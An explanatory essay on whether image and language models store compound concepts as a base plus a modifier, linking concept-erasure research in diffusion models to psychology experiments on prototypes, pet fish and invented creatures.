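# Do generative models store concepts as a base plus a modifier, and can unlearning use that structure?

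## The question and what each possible answer predicts

People can describe many concepts as a general concept plus a change. A unicorn, for example, is roughly a horse with a horn. The general concept is the *base* (horse, or car in "red car"), the change is the *modifier* (a horn, the colour red), and together they make a *compound concept*, whether or not there is a single word for it. Text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions, can produce unicorns and red cars, and language models can write about them, but this doesn't show that either kind of model stores these concepts as a base plus a modifier.

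We can see the difference by imagining that we delete a concept from a model. If we delete "unicorn", does the model still draw horses, and does it still put a horn on a rhinoceros? If we delete "red car", it would be odd if the model could no longer draw cars. It would also be a little odd if it could no longer draw red cars, since it still has the concepts of cars and tomatoes, and a user can ask for a car the colour of a tomato. What the model loses depends on how it stored the compound.

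Developers want to delete some compound concepts whose parts are harmless. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a statement by the company behind the FLUX image models, describes the danger of a user "combining lawful features into an unlawful composite image". The company's main concern is sexual imagery of children and of real people who did not consent to it. A model that could draw neither children nor the human body would be of little use for ordinary work, so the developer wants to remove the compound without losing the parts.

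### How the models work

Most of the evidence about images comes from *diffusion models*, which make a picture by removing noise from it a little at a time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design that the widely used Stable Diffusion models follow. During training, an encoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the *latent*. The training program adds random noise to the latent, and a network learns to predict the noise. Training minimises the average of

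‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise, z_t is the noised latent at step t, τ(y) is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, subtracts some of it and repeats, typically for some tens of steps. A decoder then expands the final latent into an image.

The caption enters through a *text encoder*, a network that turns the prompt into a list of vectors (strings of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. In Stable Diffusion, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains, this encoder usually comes from CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match pictures with captions. The denoising network reads the vectors through *cross-attention*. Each location in the half-finished picture computes a query, Q, and each word vector supplies a key, K, and a value, V. The layer compares every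 query with every key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives each location the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

with d the length of the key vectors. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays these weights as maps, one for each word of the prompt. The maps for "bear" and "bird" let a reader see which parts of the picture draw on which word, and how that changes from one denoising step to the next.

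The number of words in a prompt is a poor guide to how a model stores what they mean. "Red car" has two words, each with its own key and value, but the text encoder mixes the words before those are computed, so the vector at "car" may carry the colour as well. The later layers might also split "unicorn" into a horse and a horn, even though it is a single word.

Newer systems have also moved away from separate cross-attention layers. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that processes text and image data together in one transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Its encoder is a model that handles both text and images. *SeFi-Image* (2026) keeps text and image data separate in the early layers and joins them in the later ones. A result about cross-attention in an older Stable Diffusion model therefore needs to be retested before anyone applies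 it to these newer systems.

Unlike a diffusion model, which denoises a picture, a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, appends that piece and repeats. The prompt and the output are both text and pass through the same layers, so a user can write a definition in the prompt and the model can then reason with it.

### Erasing a concept and filtering it

*Concept erasure*, or concept unlearning, changes a trained model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, the *target*. The usual aim is to remove the target and preserve the model's ability to draw everything else (*VisualErase*, 2026). Many methods redirect prompts about the target to another concept, the *anchor*. "Horse" would be an obvious anchor for "unicorn". One family of methods does this with a least-squares edit to the cross-attention weights.

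Filtering does not change what a model can generate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that checks each request before the image generator receives it, and a monitor that inspects the input text and pictures and then the finished image. OpenAI tested the system on prompts it had designed to provoke violations. For one of the two generators, the checks blocked 21.9% of the prompts, and a violating image got through for 1.09%. Leaving the generator unchanged is tolerable while OpenAI runs the servers. But Black Forest Labs publishes the parameters of many of its models, and anyone can run those without a filter, so the company also trains the models to suppress certain concepts.

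The definition of "no longer produces" has become stricter. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early studies treated a concept as erased if the model failed to produce it when the prompt named it. Later work requires the concept to have the lowest possible probability under any prompt, with unrelated outputs unchanged. This stricter definition assumes a perfect judge of whether an image contains the target. Such a judge is hard to imagine for compounds, since it would have to decide, for example, whether a white horse with an ice-cream cone stuck to its forehead is a unicorn.

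An erasure can fail by *leakage*, when the target comes back, usually because a prompt describes it without naming it. It can also fail by *collateral damage*, when the model loses concepts that the engineer meant to keep. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods on objects, celebrities, art styles and other targets, found both problems. The methods had trouble suppressing the target when prompts described it indirectly, and they had trouble preserving harmless concepts that look like it.

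A model that never produces the target concept may still store it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that steer generation away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's knowledge of it. They point out that a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even for a random string of letters, so a picture without a dog in response to "image of a dog" is weak evidence that the model has lost its knowledge of dogs. In their tests of seven methods, the ones that best resisted attempts to recover the target tended to do more harm to unrelated concepts. The same problem arises in language models. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) object that most unlearning tests measure only behaviour and miss knowledge left in the parameters. *Position* (2026)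 argues that "not answering" is an incomplete standard for unlearning, because what a model learned from some data can spread well beyond the original examples.

A developer could try to avoid these problems by retraining the model without the offending data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call this removal, as opposed to suppression, which makes an output less likely and covers most of what researchers call unlearning in generative models. In their Spiderman example, pictures of people in Halloween costumes remain after the developer takes out the copyrighted pictures. Taking out everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form, which are roughly Spiderman's parts, may well remove him, but a large share of everything else would go too.

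Bogen and colleagues also describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can draw something very like Mickey Mouse with no unlicensed studio artwork in its training set. However, the training set includes people's own photographs of Mickey, from places such as Disney World, so the model need not have assembled the character from harmless pieces.

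### Four ways to store a compound

A model might store a compound as a *separate whole*. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on how neural networks encode things, Olah (2023) borrows a toy example from neuroscience in which a network has one unit for every pairing of a shape with a colour. Red circles have their own unit, red squares have another, and no unit stands for red. Switching off the red-circle unit removes red circles and affects nothing else. If models stored unicorns this way, erasing them would leave other concepts intact, though a prompt for "a horse with a horn" might still produce one. Storing every pairing separately takes many units, since ten shapes and ten colours need a hundred. Olah also warns that a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property off the network's activity, would detect "red" here perfectly well, although the network has no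 red feature.

Or the model might store *only the parts* and join them when a prompt calls for it. Olah's toy network then needs ten units for colours and ten for shapes. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, give a formal definition of this arrangement. If R(x) is the vector that represents x, the representation is compositional when

R(compound) = w₁R(base) + w₂R(modifier)

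for some positive weights w₁ and w₂. A model like this has no entry for "red car" that anyone could delete. An engineer has to damage "red", damage "car", or interfere with whatever joins them.

With *parts plus a residual*, the sum gains a term:

R(compound) = w₁R(base) + w₂R(modifier) + r

The residual, r, is whatever the base and the modifier do not account for. For example, unicorns in pictures tend to be white and slender and to appear in moonlit woods, and neither "horse" nor "horn" accounts for the woods. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who list some properties for a compound that they list for neither of its parts. For "red car", the residual could be close to zero, or it could lean towards sports cars.

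The remaining possibility is that the model stores a compound as a *region overlapping those of related concepts*, with no separate parts. Horses, ponies, unicorns and winged horses would overlap according to how alike they look or how often they appear together. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) shows a leading image generator of the time drawing a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry". Their explanation is that strawberries in training pictures are nearly always red and captions rarely mention it, so the model never learns to separate the colour from the fruit. They reproduced the effect in a small model by hiding the word "red" in the captions of red triangles. As they hid it more often, the triangles the model drew when asked for a blue one turned purple, and eventually red.

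Overlap and storage by parts predict different damage from erasing a concept. If erasing "unicorn" ruined winged horses, which resemble unicorns but are not part of them, and left the horns on rhinoceroses intact, that would be evidence for overlap and against storage by parts. Some overlap may not depend on resemblance, because a network can store more features than it has units, which Olah calls superposition, and unrelated concepts then share units. A model may also store different concepts in different ways. It could store "unicorn" whole and "red car" as parts, and its text encoder could differ from its denoising network.

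### Storing a compound and composing one on request

A model can also draw a compound that it never stored. Park and colleagues trained small diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which were not in the training set. In some runs the model drew them almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and in others it failed. When the researchers instead adjusted the model's internal signals, for example by adding the component for "blue", every run produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. The model was therefore able to draw them before an ordinary prompt could make it do so. These were simple shapes in images 32 pixels across, but something similar happened with photographs of faces. A model that had not seen women in hats still could not draw them from a prompt after two million steps, but adjusting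 its internal signals could make it draw them.

The reverse inference also fails. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) points out that a model that reproduces its training classes may have memorised them or may have learned to change one attribute at a time. Only a compound from outside the training data can distinguish the two possibilities, so a good picture of a unicorn is almost no evidence about how the model stores the concept of a unicorn.

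Even after a concept is perfectly deleted, a model that can compose concepts can rebuild it from those that remain. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Perfectly deleting "tiger" leaves "big" and "striped" in place, because "zebra" depends on them. If a user then describes a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

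This made-up example assumes that the tiger has no residual. If a tiger's face and gait are unique to tigers, the description brings back a big striped cat that is not quite a tiger. Whether that matters depends on the reason for unlearning. A near match may be acceptable when the target is a copyrighted character, but it is usually as bad as the original when the target is an abusive image.

### A worked example with arrows

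A small calculation shows how much the form of storage matters. In it, each concept is an arrow from the origin. The base is b = (1, 0), the modifier is m = (0, 1), at right angles to the base, and the compound is c = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them with no residual. *Projecting out* a concept means subtracting from every arrow its component along that concept. If the concept is an arrow u of length one, v becomes v − (v·u)u, where v·u is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

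Projecting out the compound reduces c to zero, as intended. The base becomes (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5), and the modifier becomes (−0.5, 0.5). Both are still nonzero, but they now point in opposite directions, so making something "more red" makes it equally "less car". Adding the two gives zero, so the model can no longer combine them.

Projecting out the modifier leaves the base at (1, 0), because the base has no component along m. The compound becomes (0.71, 0), which points the same way as the base but is shorter, so a request for a red car yields a car. But m becomes (0, 0), so apples and fire engines lose their red too.

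Suppose next that the compound has a residual along a third direction, r = (0, 0, 1), so that c = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Projecting out only r leaves b and m unchanged and turns c into (1, 1, 0)/√3, which points the same way as b + m. This removes what was specific to the compound, but users can still ask for the base and modifier together.

Projecting out this whole compound, rather than just its residual, also does less harm than before. The base and the modifier end up 120 degrees apart instead of 180. If the residual is three times as long as either part, the angle is about 96 degrees, close to the original 90, so a compound with a very large residual behaves almost like a separate whole. Any neighbour whose component along the target is 0.8 of its length keeps only 0.6 of its length after the projection, whether or not it is part of the target. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of overlap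 in real models under the name *entanglement*.

All of this is an illustration and not a finding about any model. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and pass through many layers that bend them, and an erasure method need not be a projection at all. The right angle between b and m does have some support for simple attributes: Stein and colleagues found that in CLIP the vectors for colours lie roughly at right angles to the vectors for shapes, while two colours do not lie at right angles to each other. That is no reason to expect a right angle between "horse" and "horn". Still, the arithmetic gives three predictions that experiments on real models can test:

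- If a compound is nothing more than its parts, erasing it should damage the base and the modifier together, and the model should have trouble joining what remains of them.
- Erasing the modifier should turn the compound into its base and spare the base, but the modifier should also disappear from every other concept that uses it.
- If a compound has a residual and a method removes only that, the base and the modifier should both survive, and a prompt that spells them out should still produce a plain version of the compound.

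## Human experiments on compound concepts

Psychologists have studied compound concepts by asking people questions, such as how good an example of a red fruit a tomato is, what pet birds are like, or whether chess is a sport. From the answers, they try to work out how people get from the parts of a compound to the whole. They can't delete "unicorn" from a person's memory to test whether the person also loses "horse". Ratings of words are only indirect evidence of how people think, but they are regular enough to rule out some simple accounts.

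### Prototypes

On the older view, a concept is a definition, a list of features that all its members share and that nothing else has in full. This more or less works for "bachelor" but not for "fruit". In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people instead hold a *prototype* of fruit, a summary of its typical features, and count something as a fruit if it is similar enough to the prototype. *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) begins with a fanciful list of animal classes, including one for embalmed animals and another for animals belonging to the Emperor. Ordinary categories are very different, because they group things whose features tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers, for example, also tend to have wings, fly and build nests, and we call them birds.

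James Hampton (1991), in *The combination of prototype concepts*, reviews the evidence for prototypes. People disagree about borderline cases, such as whether tomatoes are fruits, and the same person may answer differently on another day. They rate apples as much more typical fruits than olives, which is odd if both equally meet a definition. When they describe birds, they list flying alongside feathers, although some birds can't fly. The features that all members of a category share are often too few to define it.

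In Hampton's version of the theory, each feature has a weight, and an object's similarity to the prototype is usually the weighted sum of the features it has. People treat the object as a member of the category if its similarity is above some threshold. A thrush and an ostrich are both well above the threshold for "bird", so people call both birds, though they rate the thrush as far more typical. Membership and typicality are therefore separate judgments, even if both depend on the same similarity score.

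### The pet fish problem

People can't have learned a prototype for every phrase from examples, since they have never seen examples of most of them. They still understand a phrase like "striped apple" the first time they hear it. If concepts are prototypes, people must have some way to work out what is typical of a compound from what they know about its parts.

The simplest proposal uses only the typicality ratings. *Fuzzy logic*, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s, gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and has two candidate rules for "and". One takes the lower of the two degrees, and the other multiplies them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a guppy scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. The first rule would give it 0.4 as a pet fish, and the second would give it 0.2. But Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a poor example of a pet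 and of a fish, yet a very good example of a pet fish. Neither rule can produce this result, because neither can give the compound a higher score than its parts.

No formula can predict how well an item fits a compound concept from only its scores on the two parts. *Typicality and Compositionality* (Hampton and Jönsson, 2012) describes another of Osherson and Smith's examples, a shape halfway between a circle and a square. It is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better "round square" than "round circle", even though the scores and the adjective are the same in both cases. People must be combining what they know about the two concepts. For example, pets are typically furry and live at home, and fish are typically scaly and live in the wild, but pet fish such as guppies are scaly and live at home.

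The guppy is the argument's most famous example, but it was an unchecked intuition until the psychologist Gert Storms and colleagues tested it. People's ratings did not show the effect. Hampton and Jönsson add that plenty of other examples do, so the argument still holds.

### How an adjective changes a prototype

Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, worked out in detail how an adjective might change a noun. They call their account the *selective modification model*. In it, a prototype consists of attributes, such as colour and shape, and each attribute has several possible values, such as red, green and brown. Each value has a number of "votes", which measure how prominent it is in the concept. Each attribute also has a weight, its *diagnosticity*, which measures how useful it is for telling members of the category from members of rival categories. Adding an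 adjective involves three steps:

1. Find the attribute that the adjective describes. For "red", this is colour.
2. Move all of that attribute's votes to the value that the adjective names.
3. Increase the attribute's weight.

The third step is less obvious than the other two. Someone looking for an apple may have to tell apples from oranges, and shape, texture and colour could all help. If they want a red apple, they may have to tell it from a green one, and only colour helps with that.

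To find how typical an object is, we compare its votes with those of the prototype:

typicality = Σ weight × (shared votes − votes only in the prototype − votes only in the object)

The sum runs over the attributes. When Smith and colleagues fit the formula to data, they also give each of the three terms in the brackets its own multiplier, but they set all the multipliers to one in their worked example.

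In that example, the prototype of an apple has 25 votes for red and 5 for green, and colour has a weight of 1. Shape has a weight of 0.5, with 15 votes for round and 5 for another shape. Texture has a weight of 0.25, with 25 votes for smooth and 5 for rough. A particular red apple has 30 votes for red, 20 for round and 30 for smooth. Its typicality as an apple is

1 × (25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15 + 2.5 + 3.75 = 21.25

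To get "red apple", we move the 5 green votes to red and double the weight of colour. The same apple now scores

2 × (30 − 0 − 0) + 2.5 + 3.75 = 66.25

Smith and colleagues chose the votes and the doubling for illustration. Rounded, the scores for this apple and for a brown one are:

| Object | As an "apple" | As a "red apple" | As a "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
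| Brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

These numbers reproduce three earlier findings. An object that fits the whole phrase is more typical of the phrase than of the noun alone, and an object that doesn't fit is less typical of the phrase than of the noun. The increase in typicality is larger when the adjective is unusual for the noun. Adding "brown" raises the brown apple's typicality by 120 points, while adding "red" raises the red apple's by only 45.

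Selective modification differs from adding a modifier vector to a base vector, as in the formula for storage by parts. A sum of "brown" and "apple" would keep some of the apple's usual red, whereas selective modification replaces the red entirely with brown. *Rules For Conceptual Combination* (Thagard, 1984) had also proposed rules for combining prototypes, and Smith and colleagues describe the central idea as a stated value replacing a default one. When the image generator drew a red strawberry for "yellow strawberry", the default replaced the stated value instead.

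To test the model on real ratings, Smith and colleagues had 60 students write down properties of fruits and vegetables, with 90 seconds for each item. Each property got one vote for every student who mentioned it. Another 30 students then rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each item was of categories such as "vegetable" and "red vegetable". A tomato, for example, scored 3.33 as a fruit and 6.37 as a red fruit.

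For phrases such as "red vegetable" and "long vegetable", the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", apparently because hardly any of the fruits on the list were white or long. Two further experiments left out those adjectives, and the average correlations for the phrases were 0.94 and 0.81. These correlations are impressive because the model's votes come from a different task, but the researchers adjusted the multipliers and the increase in the attribute's weight to fit the ratings, so the scores are not pure predictions.

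The experiments also included longer phrases. In the extended model, "very" multiplies the votes for red, "slightly" reduces them, and "non" makes them negative. The average correlation fell from 0.91 with an adjective alone to 0.76 with one adverb added, and to about 0.56 with two, as in "very slightly red fruit". Part of the decline came from raters agreeing less with each other about the longest phrases. "Slightly" also caused problems, perhaps because some people take "slightly red" to mean "at least slightly red", which would include strawberries. Even so, the model works less well with several modifiers than with one.

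### Modifiers that change more than one thing

In selective modification, "red" affects only colour. Smith and colleagues concede that this may be too strict, since a brownish apple is also likely to be shrivelled and less sweet. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that people judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but judged large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones, so "wooden" changed the expected size as well as the material.

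Smith and colleagues offer another explanation, that people have seen many wooden spoons and remember that they are large. If so, the size comes from memory and not from combining "wooden" with "spoon". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because wooden spoons are so familiar.

Smith and colleagues say that their model can't handle some other kinds of adjective. "Upside-down fruit" uses an attribute, orientation, that is probably not in the prototype of fruit, so people would have to add it before they could set its value. "Fake" cancels much of the base. A fake apple might have the colour and shape of an apple, but its texture, taste and origin are wrong, and it is not an apple. An alleged apple, by contrast, may turn out to be a real one. A fake apple is still easy to describe with a base and a modifier, but the modifier has to specify which features of the base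 remain, and the result falls outside the base category.

When the modifier is a noun, people also have to work out how the two nouns are related, because the same noun can play different roles in different phrases. Hampton compares "hand wound", where the hand is wounded, with "gun wound", where the gun caused the wound. In "hand repair" and "gun repair" the roles are reversed, because the hand does the repairing and the gun is repaired.

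Edward Wisniewski distinguished between interpreting a noun-noun phrase by linking the two things with a relation and interpreting it by transferring a property from one to the other. An apartment dog is a dog that lives in an apartment, but a shark lawyer is presumably a lawyer with some of a shark's character. Christina Gagné and Edward Shoben put more emphasis on people's experience with the first noun, proposing that people try the relation it has most often had in other phrases. On their account, people take a "chocolate cat" to be a cat made of chocolate because "chocolate" usually describes what something is made of, and a cat that eats chocolate comes to mind less easily.

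People then fill in further details from general knowledge. Smith and colleagues mention that an apartment dog is probably smaller, quieter and better behaved than most dogs. These traits are not part of the concept "apartment", nor are they true of dogs in general. A simple sum of a base and a modifier also does not include the relation "lives in", which would have to be part of the residual or of the method of combining them.

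### Properties that people keep, lose and add

Hampton studied what happens to the properties of two concepts when people combine them. He used phrases such as "pets which are also birds" to make sure that people thought of the overlap between the two categories. In a 1987 study, some participants listed properties of each category and of the compound. Others then rated how important every property on the combined list was for each category and for the compound, on a scale from "necessarily true" to "necessarily false".

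Most of the results fit a weighted average of a property's importance for each part. A property that was important for both pets and birds was important for pet birds, and one that was important for only one of them usually fell in between. The average's predictions had a correlation of around 0.8 with the ratings. With very few exceptions, a property that people considered necessary for one part was also necessary for the compound, so a pet fish must have gills if all fish must. Properties that were impossible for one part were likewise impossible for the compound.

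People also adjusted for conflicts between the parts. Migrating, unlike singing, does not go well with being a pet. Hampton had participants rate how well each distinctive property of one category fitted with the other category. These ratings helped to predict how important the property was for pet birds, beyond what the average predicted.

He combines these findings in the *composite prototype model*. In this model, people start with all the properties of both concepts, keep the necessary ones, average the importance of the others and drop those whose average is low. They then remove properties that conflict. In his example, pet fish get "lives at home" and "not eaten" from pets, and gills and fins from fish. A guppy shares two of these four properties with a typical pet and two with a typical fish, but all four with a typical pet fish.

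The same account explains why people break the rules of logic when they sort things into compounds. In studies Hampton published in 1988, people often said that chess was not a sport but later agreed that it was "a sport which is also a game". Chess is a very typical game, which seems to make up for its weakness as a sport. The pattern held for all seven pairs of categories he tested. In another experiment, which used ordinary noun phrases, people counted blackboards as school furniture but not as furniture, so a compound can include things that people exclude from its base.

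The average cannot explain *emergent properties*, which people attribute to the compound but to neither of its parts. These were surprisingly rare in the 1987 study. *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996) counts only 3 among 174 properties under a strict rule. The rule required a property to be important for both orders of the phrase ("birds which are pets" and "pets which are birds") and unimportant for both parts. The three properties were that pet birds are small, that pet birds are kept in cages, and that sports which are games have spectators. Accepting properties that were important for just one order raised the total to 11.

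But dividing by 174 understates how often properties emerge, since most of those properties were already important for at least one of the parts and so could not have been emergent. Only 37 were unimportant for both parts, and 3 of those (about 8%) were emergent. The categories, such as tools and weapons, were also familiar, so combining them may reveal little that is new.

Emergent properties are much more common when the compound needs explaining. Hampton and two colleagues asked people to describe unlikely combinations of social types, such as a socialist stockbroker, from the point of view of one of the two groups. Of 63 properties that people judged false of both types, 22 (35%) were true of the combination. Some of these are unsurprising, such as "confused" and "unconventional". Others explain how someone came to be in that position. For example, participants taking an Oxford graduate's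 viewpoint suggested that an Oxford graduate who worked in a factory was lazy or disaffected, or had perhaps had a breakdown.

Surprise alone doesn't seem to be enough, however. Hampton also describes a study by Sarah Hampson, who paired clashing personality traits, such as "thorough" and "haphazard", and asked what behaviour to expect from someone with both. People dropped some of the behaviour they expected from one trait or the other, but added nothing new. Hampton tentatively suggests that people may need to imagine a character to explain a strange combination of jobs or politics, whereas a strange character doesn't imply any particular behaviour. One study of traits is not much evidence for this.

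In an extreme version of the task, close to inventing a creature, 19 people imagined objects such as a bicycle that is also a stove or a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. By Hampton's own rough count, their descriptions contained about 220 properties that came from one of the two concepts and 170 that belonged only to the combination. Fruit rots but furniture should last, and people resolved this conflict in different ways, so the same two concepts produced different compounds. Some people invented a fruit that took years to decay, others replaced the furniture when it rotted, and others left the fruit growing on its vine in the living room.

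### Remembering a compound and working it out

Emergent properties can come from memory. People who know about parrots and budgerigars can recall that they live in cages, without deriving it from "pet" and "bird". Hampton calls this *extensional feedback*, because the information comes from actual members of the category. This knowledge belongs to the compound as a whole. For instance, nobody could have predicted from "pet" and "bird" that some pet birds talk, because that depends on which species people happened to domesticate.

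These properties can also come from reasoning. Someone who had never heard of a pet skunk might see a problem with keeping one indoors and suppose that a vet has removed its scent glands. Memory and reasoning can also produce the same property. A person who had never seen a pet bird might still work out that it needs a cage, because it can fly away and doesn't much want human company. If we could delete someone's memories of pet birds, they would no longer know that pet birds talk, but they might work out again that pet birds need cages. Similarly, if a model's concept of a tiger were deleted, describing a big, striped cat could recover most of it.

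Hampton tried to shut out memory by using negated phrases, such as "dwellings which are not buildings". If something is true of no dwellings, it should be true of no dwellings that aren't buildings, whatever examples come to mind. Yet of 51 properties that people had said were true of no members of the larger category, they said 6 were true of at least a tenth of the smaller one. For instance, they had said that no dwellings are for relaxing away from home, but when asked about dwellings that aren't buildings, they seem to have thought of tents. The base concept, "dwelling", covered more in the phrase than it did alone.

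Researchers have also measured how quickly people access the properties of a phrase and those of its noun. Ken Springer and Gregory Murphy reported in 1992 that people confirmed "boiled celery is soft" faster than "boiled celery is green". Softness belongs to the phrase and greenness comes from the noun, so the result seemed to show that people reach the meaning of the whole phrase without first going through the properties of celery. Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, point out that people could take their time in that experiment, and that asking whether boiled celery is green is odd. In a later study, Brian McElree, Murphy and Tamara Ochoa made people respond at set moments and found that the noun's properties were available significantly earlier than the phrase's. This is evidence that people use the base when they interpret a compound, at least for phrases like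 these.

People cannot rely only on stored compounds or only on combining parts. They can understand "pet scorpion" without having stored it, but they also know things about pet birds that they could not work out from "pet" and "bird". Single words vary in the same way. A speaker has to store the meaning of "strawberry" because it does not follow from "straw" and "berry". The meaning of "blueberry" is much closer to its parts, but someone who knew only the parts would not know which blue berry it was. People can store a familiar compound whole and still be able to break it into parts, so finding that they can do the second does not show that they have no separate memory of the compound.

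### The dispute over whether prototypes compose

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore think that pet fish show something more drastic, namely that concepts are not prototypes at all. Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, defend what they call the Standard Objection. Its steps are:

1. Concepts are productive: from a limited stock of them, people can form an unlimited number of new ones.
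2. They can do this only if concepts are compositional, which means that the content of a complex concept depends on nothing except its parts and how they are joined.
3. Prototypes are not compositional. The prototypes of "pet" and "fish", together with the way the phrase joins them, do not settle what a typical pet fish is like.
4. Therefore concepts are not prototypes.

A related argument appeals to what philosophers call systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which makes sense if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order.

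Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*, accept that many concepts have stereotypes but deny that this determines what the concepts are. In their preferred theory, "pet fish" is simply a structure containing the concepts PET and FISH. Anything else people believe about pet fish comes afterwards, from their knowledge of the world.

In 1995, Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee partly defended prototypes by distinguishing how typical something is of a category from whether it belongs to that category. On their account, something is a pet fish exactly when it is both a pet and a fish, even though typicality follows other rules. This removes the conflict between the guppy example and logic, but it also gives up the claim that similarity to a prototype decides what belongs to a category. Hampton's results also challenge this account, because his participants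 broke the logical rule when judging whether chess belonged to a category, as well as when judging how typical it was. Fodor and Lepore replied that the objection holds even for the simplest examples.

Hampton and Jönsson reject the second step and accept the third. In their view, the content of a compound depends on its parts, on how they are joined and on general knowledge. They argue that rules people can apply repeatedly are enough to explain productivity. For example, people can use Wisniewski's rules to turn "apartment dog" into "apartment dog coat" and then "apartment dog coat cleaner", with no obvious end. Systematicity is no harder to explain, since anyone who can combine sports with games can combine games with sports.

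This seems a fair answer to the argument as stated, but it makes the theory less predictive. If general knowledge can enter at any point, nobody can predict the prototype of a compound from its parts alone, and the theory gives little indication of which knowledge people will use. The rival theory has the same gap, because it leaves everything interesting about pet fish to a later stage that it doesn't describe. Which side is right about the word "concept" matters less for how compounds are stored, since both sides agree that what people know about pet fish goes beyond what they know about pets and fish.

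### Whether a modifier weakens the base

Connolly and colleagues also tested whether people carry the typical properties of a noun over to a phrase. If sofas have backrests, and nothing about "uncomfortable" suggests otherwise, then uncomfortable sofas should have backrests too. Different groups rated how likely sentences such as "penguins live in cold climates" and "solitary penguins live in cold climates" were to be true. Sentences with modifiers got lower ratings, even with an adjective as harmless as "flightless". They concluded that people do not simply assume that a compound has the typical properties of its base. They add that this assumption would be unreliable, because each extra modifier takes the phrase further from a typical case.

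Jönsson and Hampton think the experiment exaggerates the effect. They showed people both versions of each sentence and asked which was more likely to be true, with "equally likely" as an option. People chose that option 69% of the time for typical modifiers and 61% for unusual ones. With two unusual modifiers, as in "solitary migrant penguins", they still chose it 60% of the time.

When people did prefer the sentence without a modifier, they could usually say why. Some thought it was strange to mention flightless penguins when the claim was true of penguins in general. Others had a specific reason to expect a difference, such as unripe peaches being less juicy. Jönsson and Hampton estimated that fewer than one in ten judgements with unusual modifiers showed a loss of confidence that neither reason explained.

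Jönsson and Hampton's method has its own bias, since seeing two nearly identical sentences together may encourage people to treat them alike. But they also repeated the original design with separate sentences and again found lower ratings for phrases with modifiers. The properties people were surest of for the noun also tended to be those they were surest of for the phrase, with correlations of 0.41 for one unusual modifier and 0.45 for two. This is moderate evidence that people start from the base and become somewhat less confident as they add modifiers.

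The prototype models also predict a weaker base. In selective modification, increasing the weight of colour reduces the relative importance of shape and texture. In Hampton's model, averaging reduces the importance of a property that only one of the parts has. The reduction can even lead to logical errors, as when some people rated "all strawberries have seeds" as more likely than "all Lithuanian strawberries have seeds", although the first statement implies the second.

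A base plus a modifier is a good first approximation of how people understand compound concepts. How much it leaves out depends on the compound, from very little for "red vegetable" to a good deal for "socialist stockbroker". These experiments alone don't show how image or language models store concepts. A model trained on people's pictures and sentences could reproduce their belief that pet birds live in cages and still store "pet bird" in any of the four ways.

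## Human experiments on invented creatures and characters

Most of the phrases in these experiments, such as "pet bird" and "red vegetable", describe things that exist, so people could rely on memories of real examples. That is harder with an invented creature. If someone draws an animal that nobody has seen, its familiar parts must come from concepts the person already had, and those parts may show which concept the person started from.

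### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to imagine and draw animals from another planet. Most of the animals were symmetrical and had sense organs and limbs, even when Ward told the students to use their wildest imagination. He called this *structured imagination*, because people's existing concepts give their inventions a predictable structure.

Ward's group later gave the task to 71 more students. The instructions described a planet very different from Earth and asked for a drawing clear enough for a stranger to recognise the creature. The left and right sides matched in 91% of the drawings. Eyes, ears, a nose or a mouth appeared in 99%, and arms, legs, wings or fins in 97%. Ward had found similar percentages in 1994.

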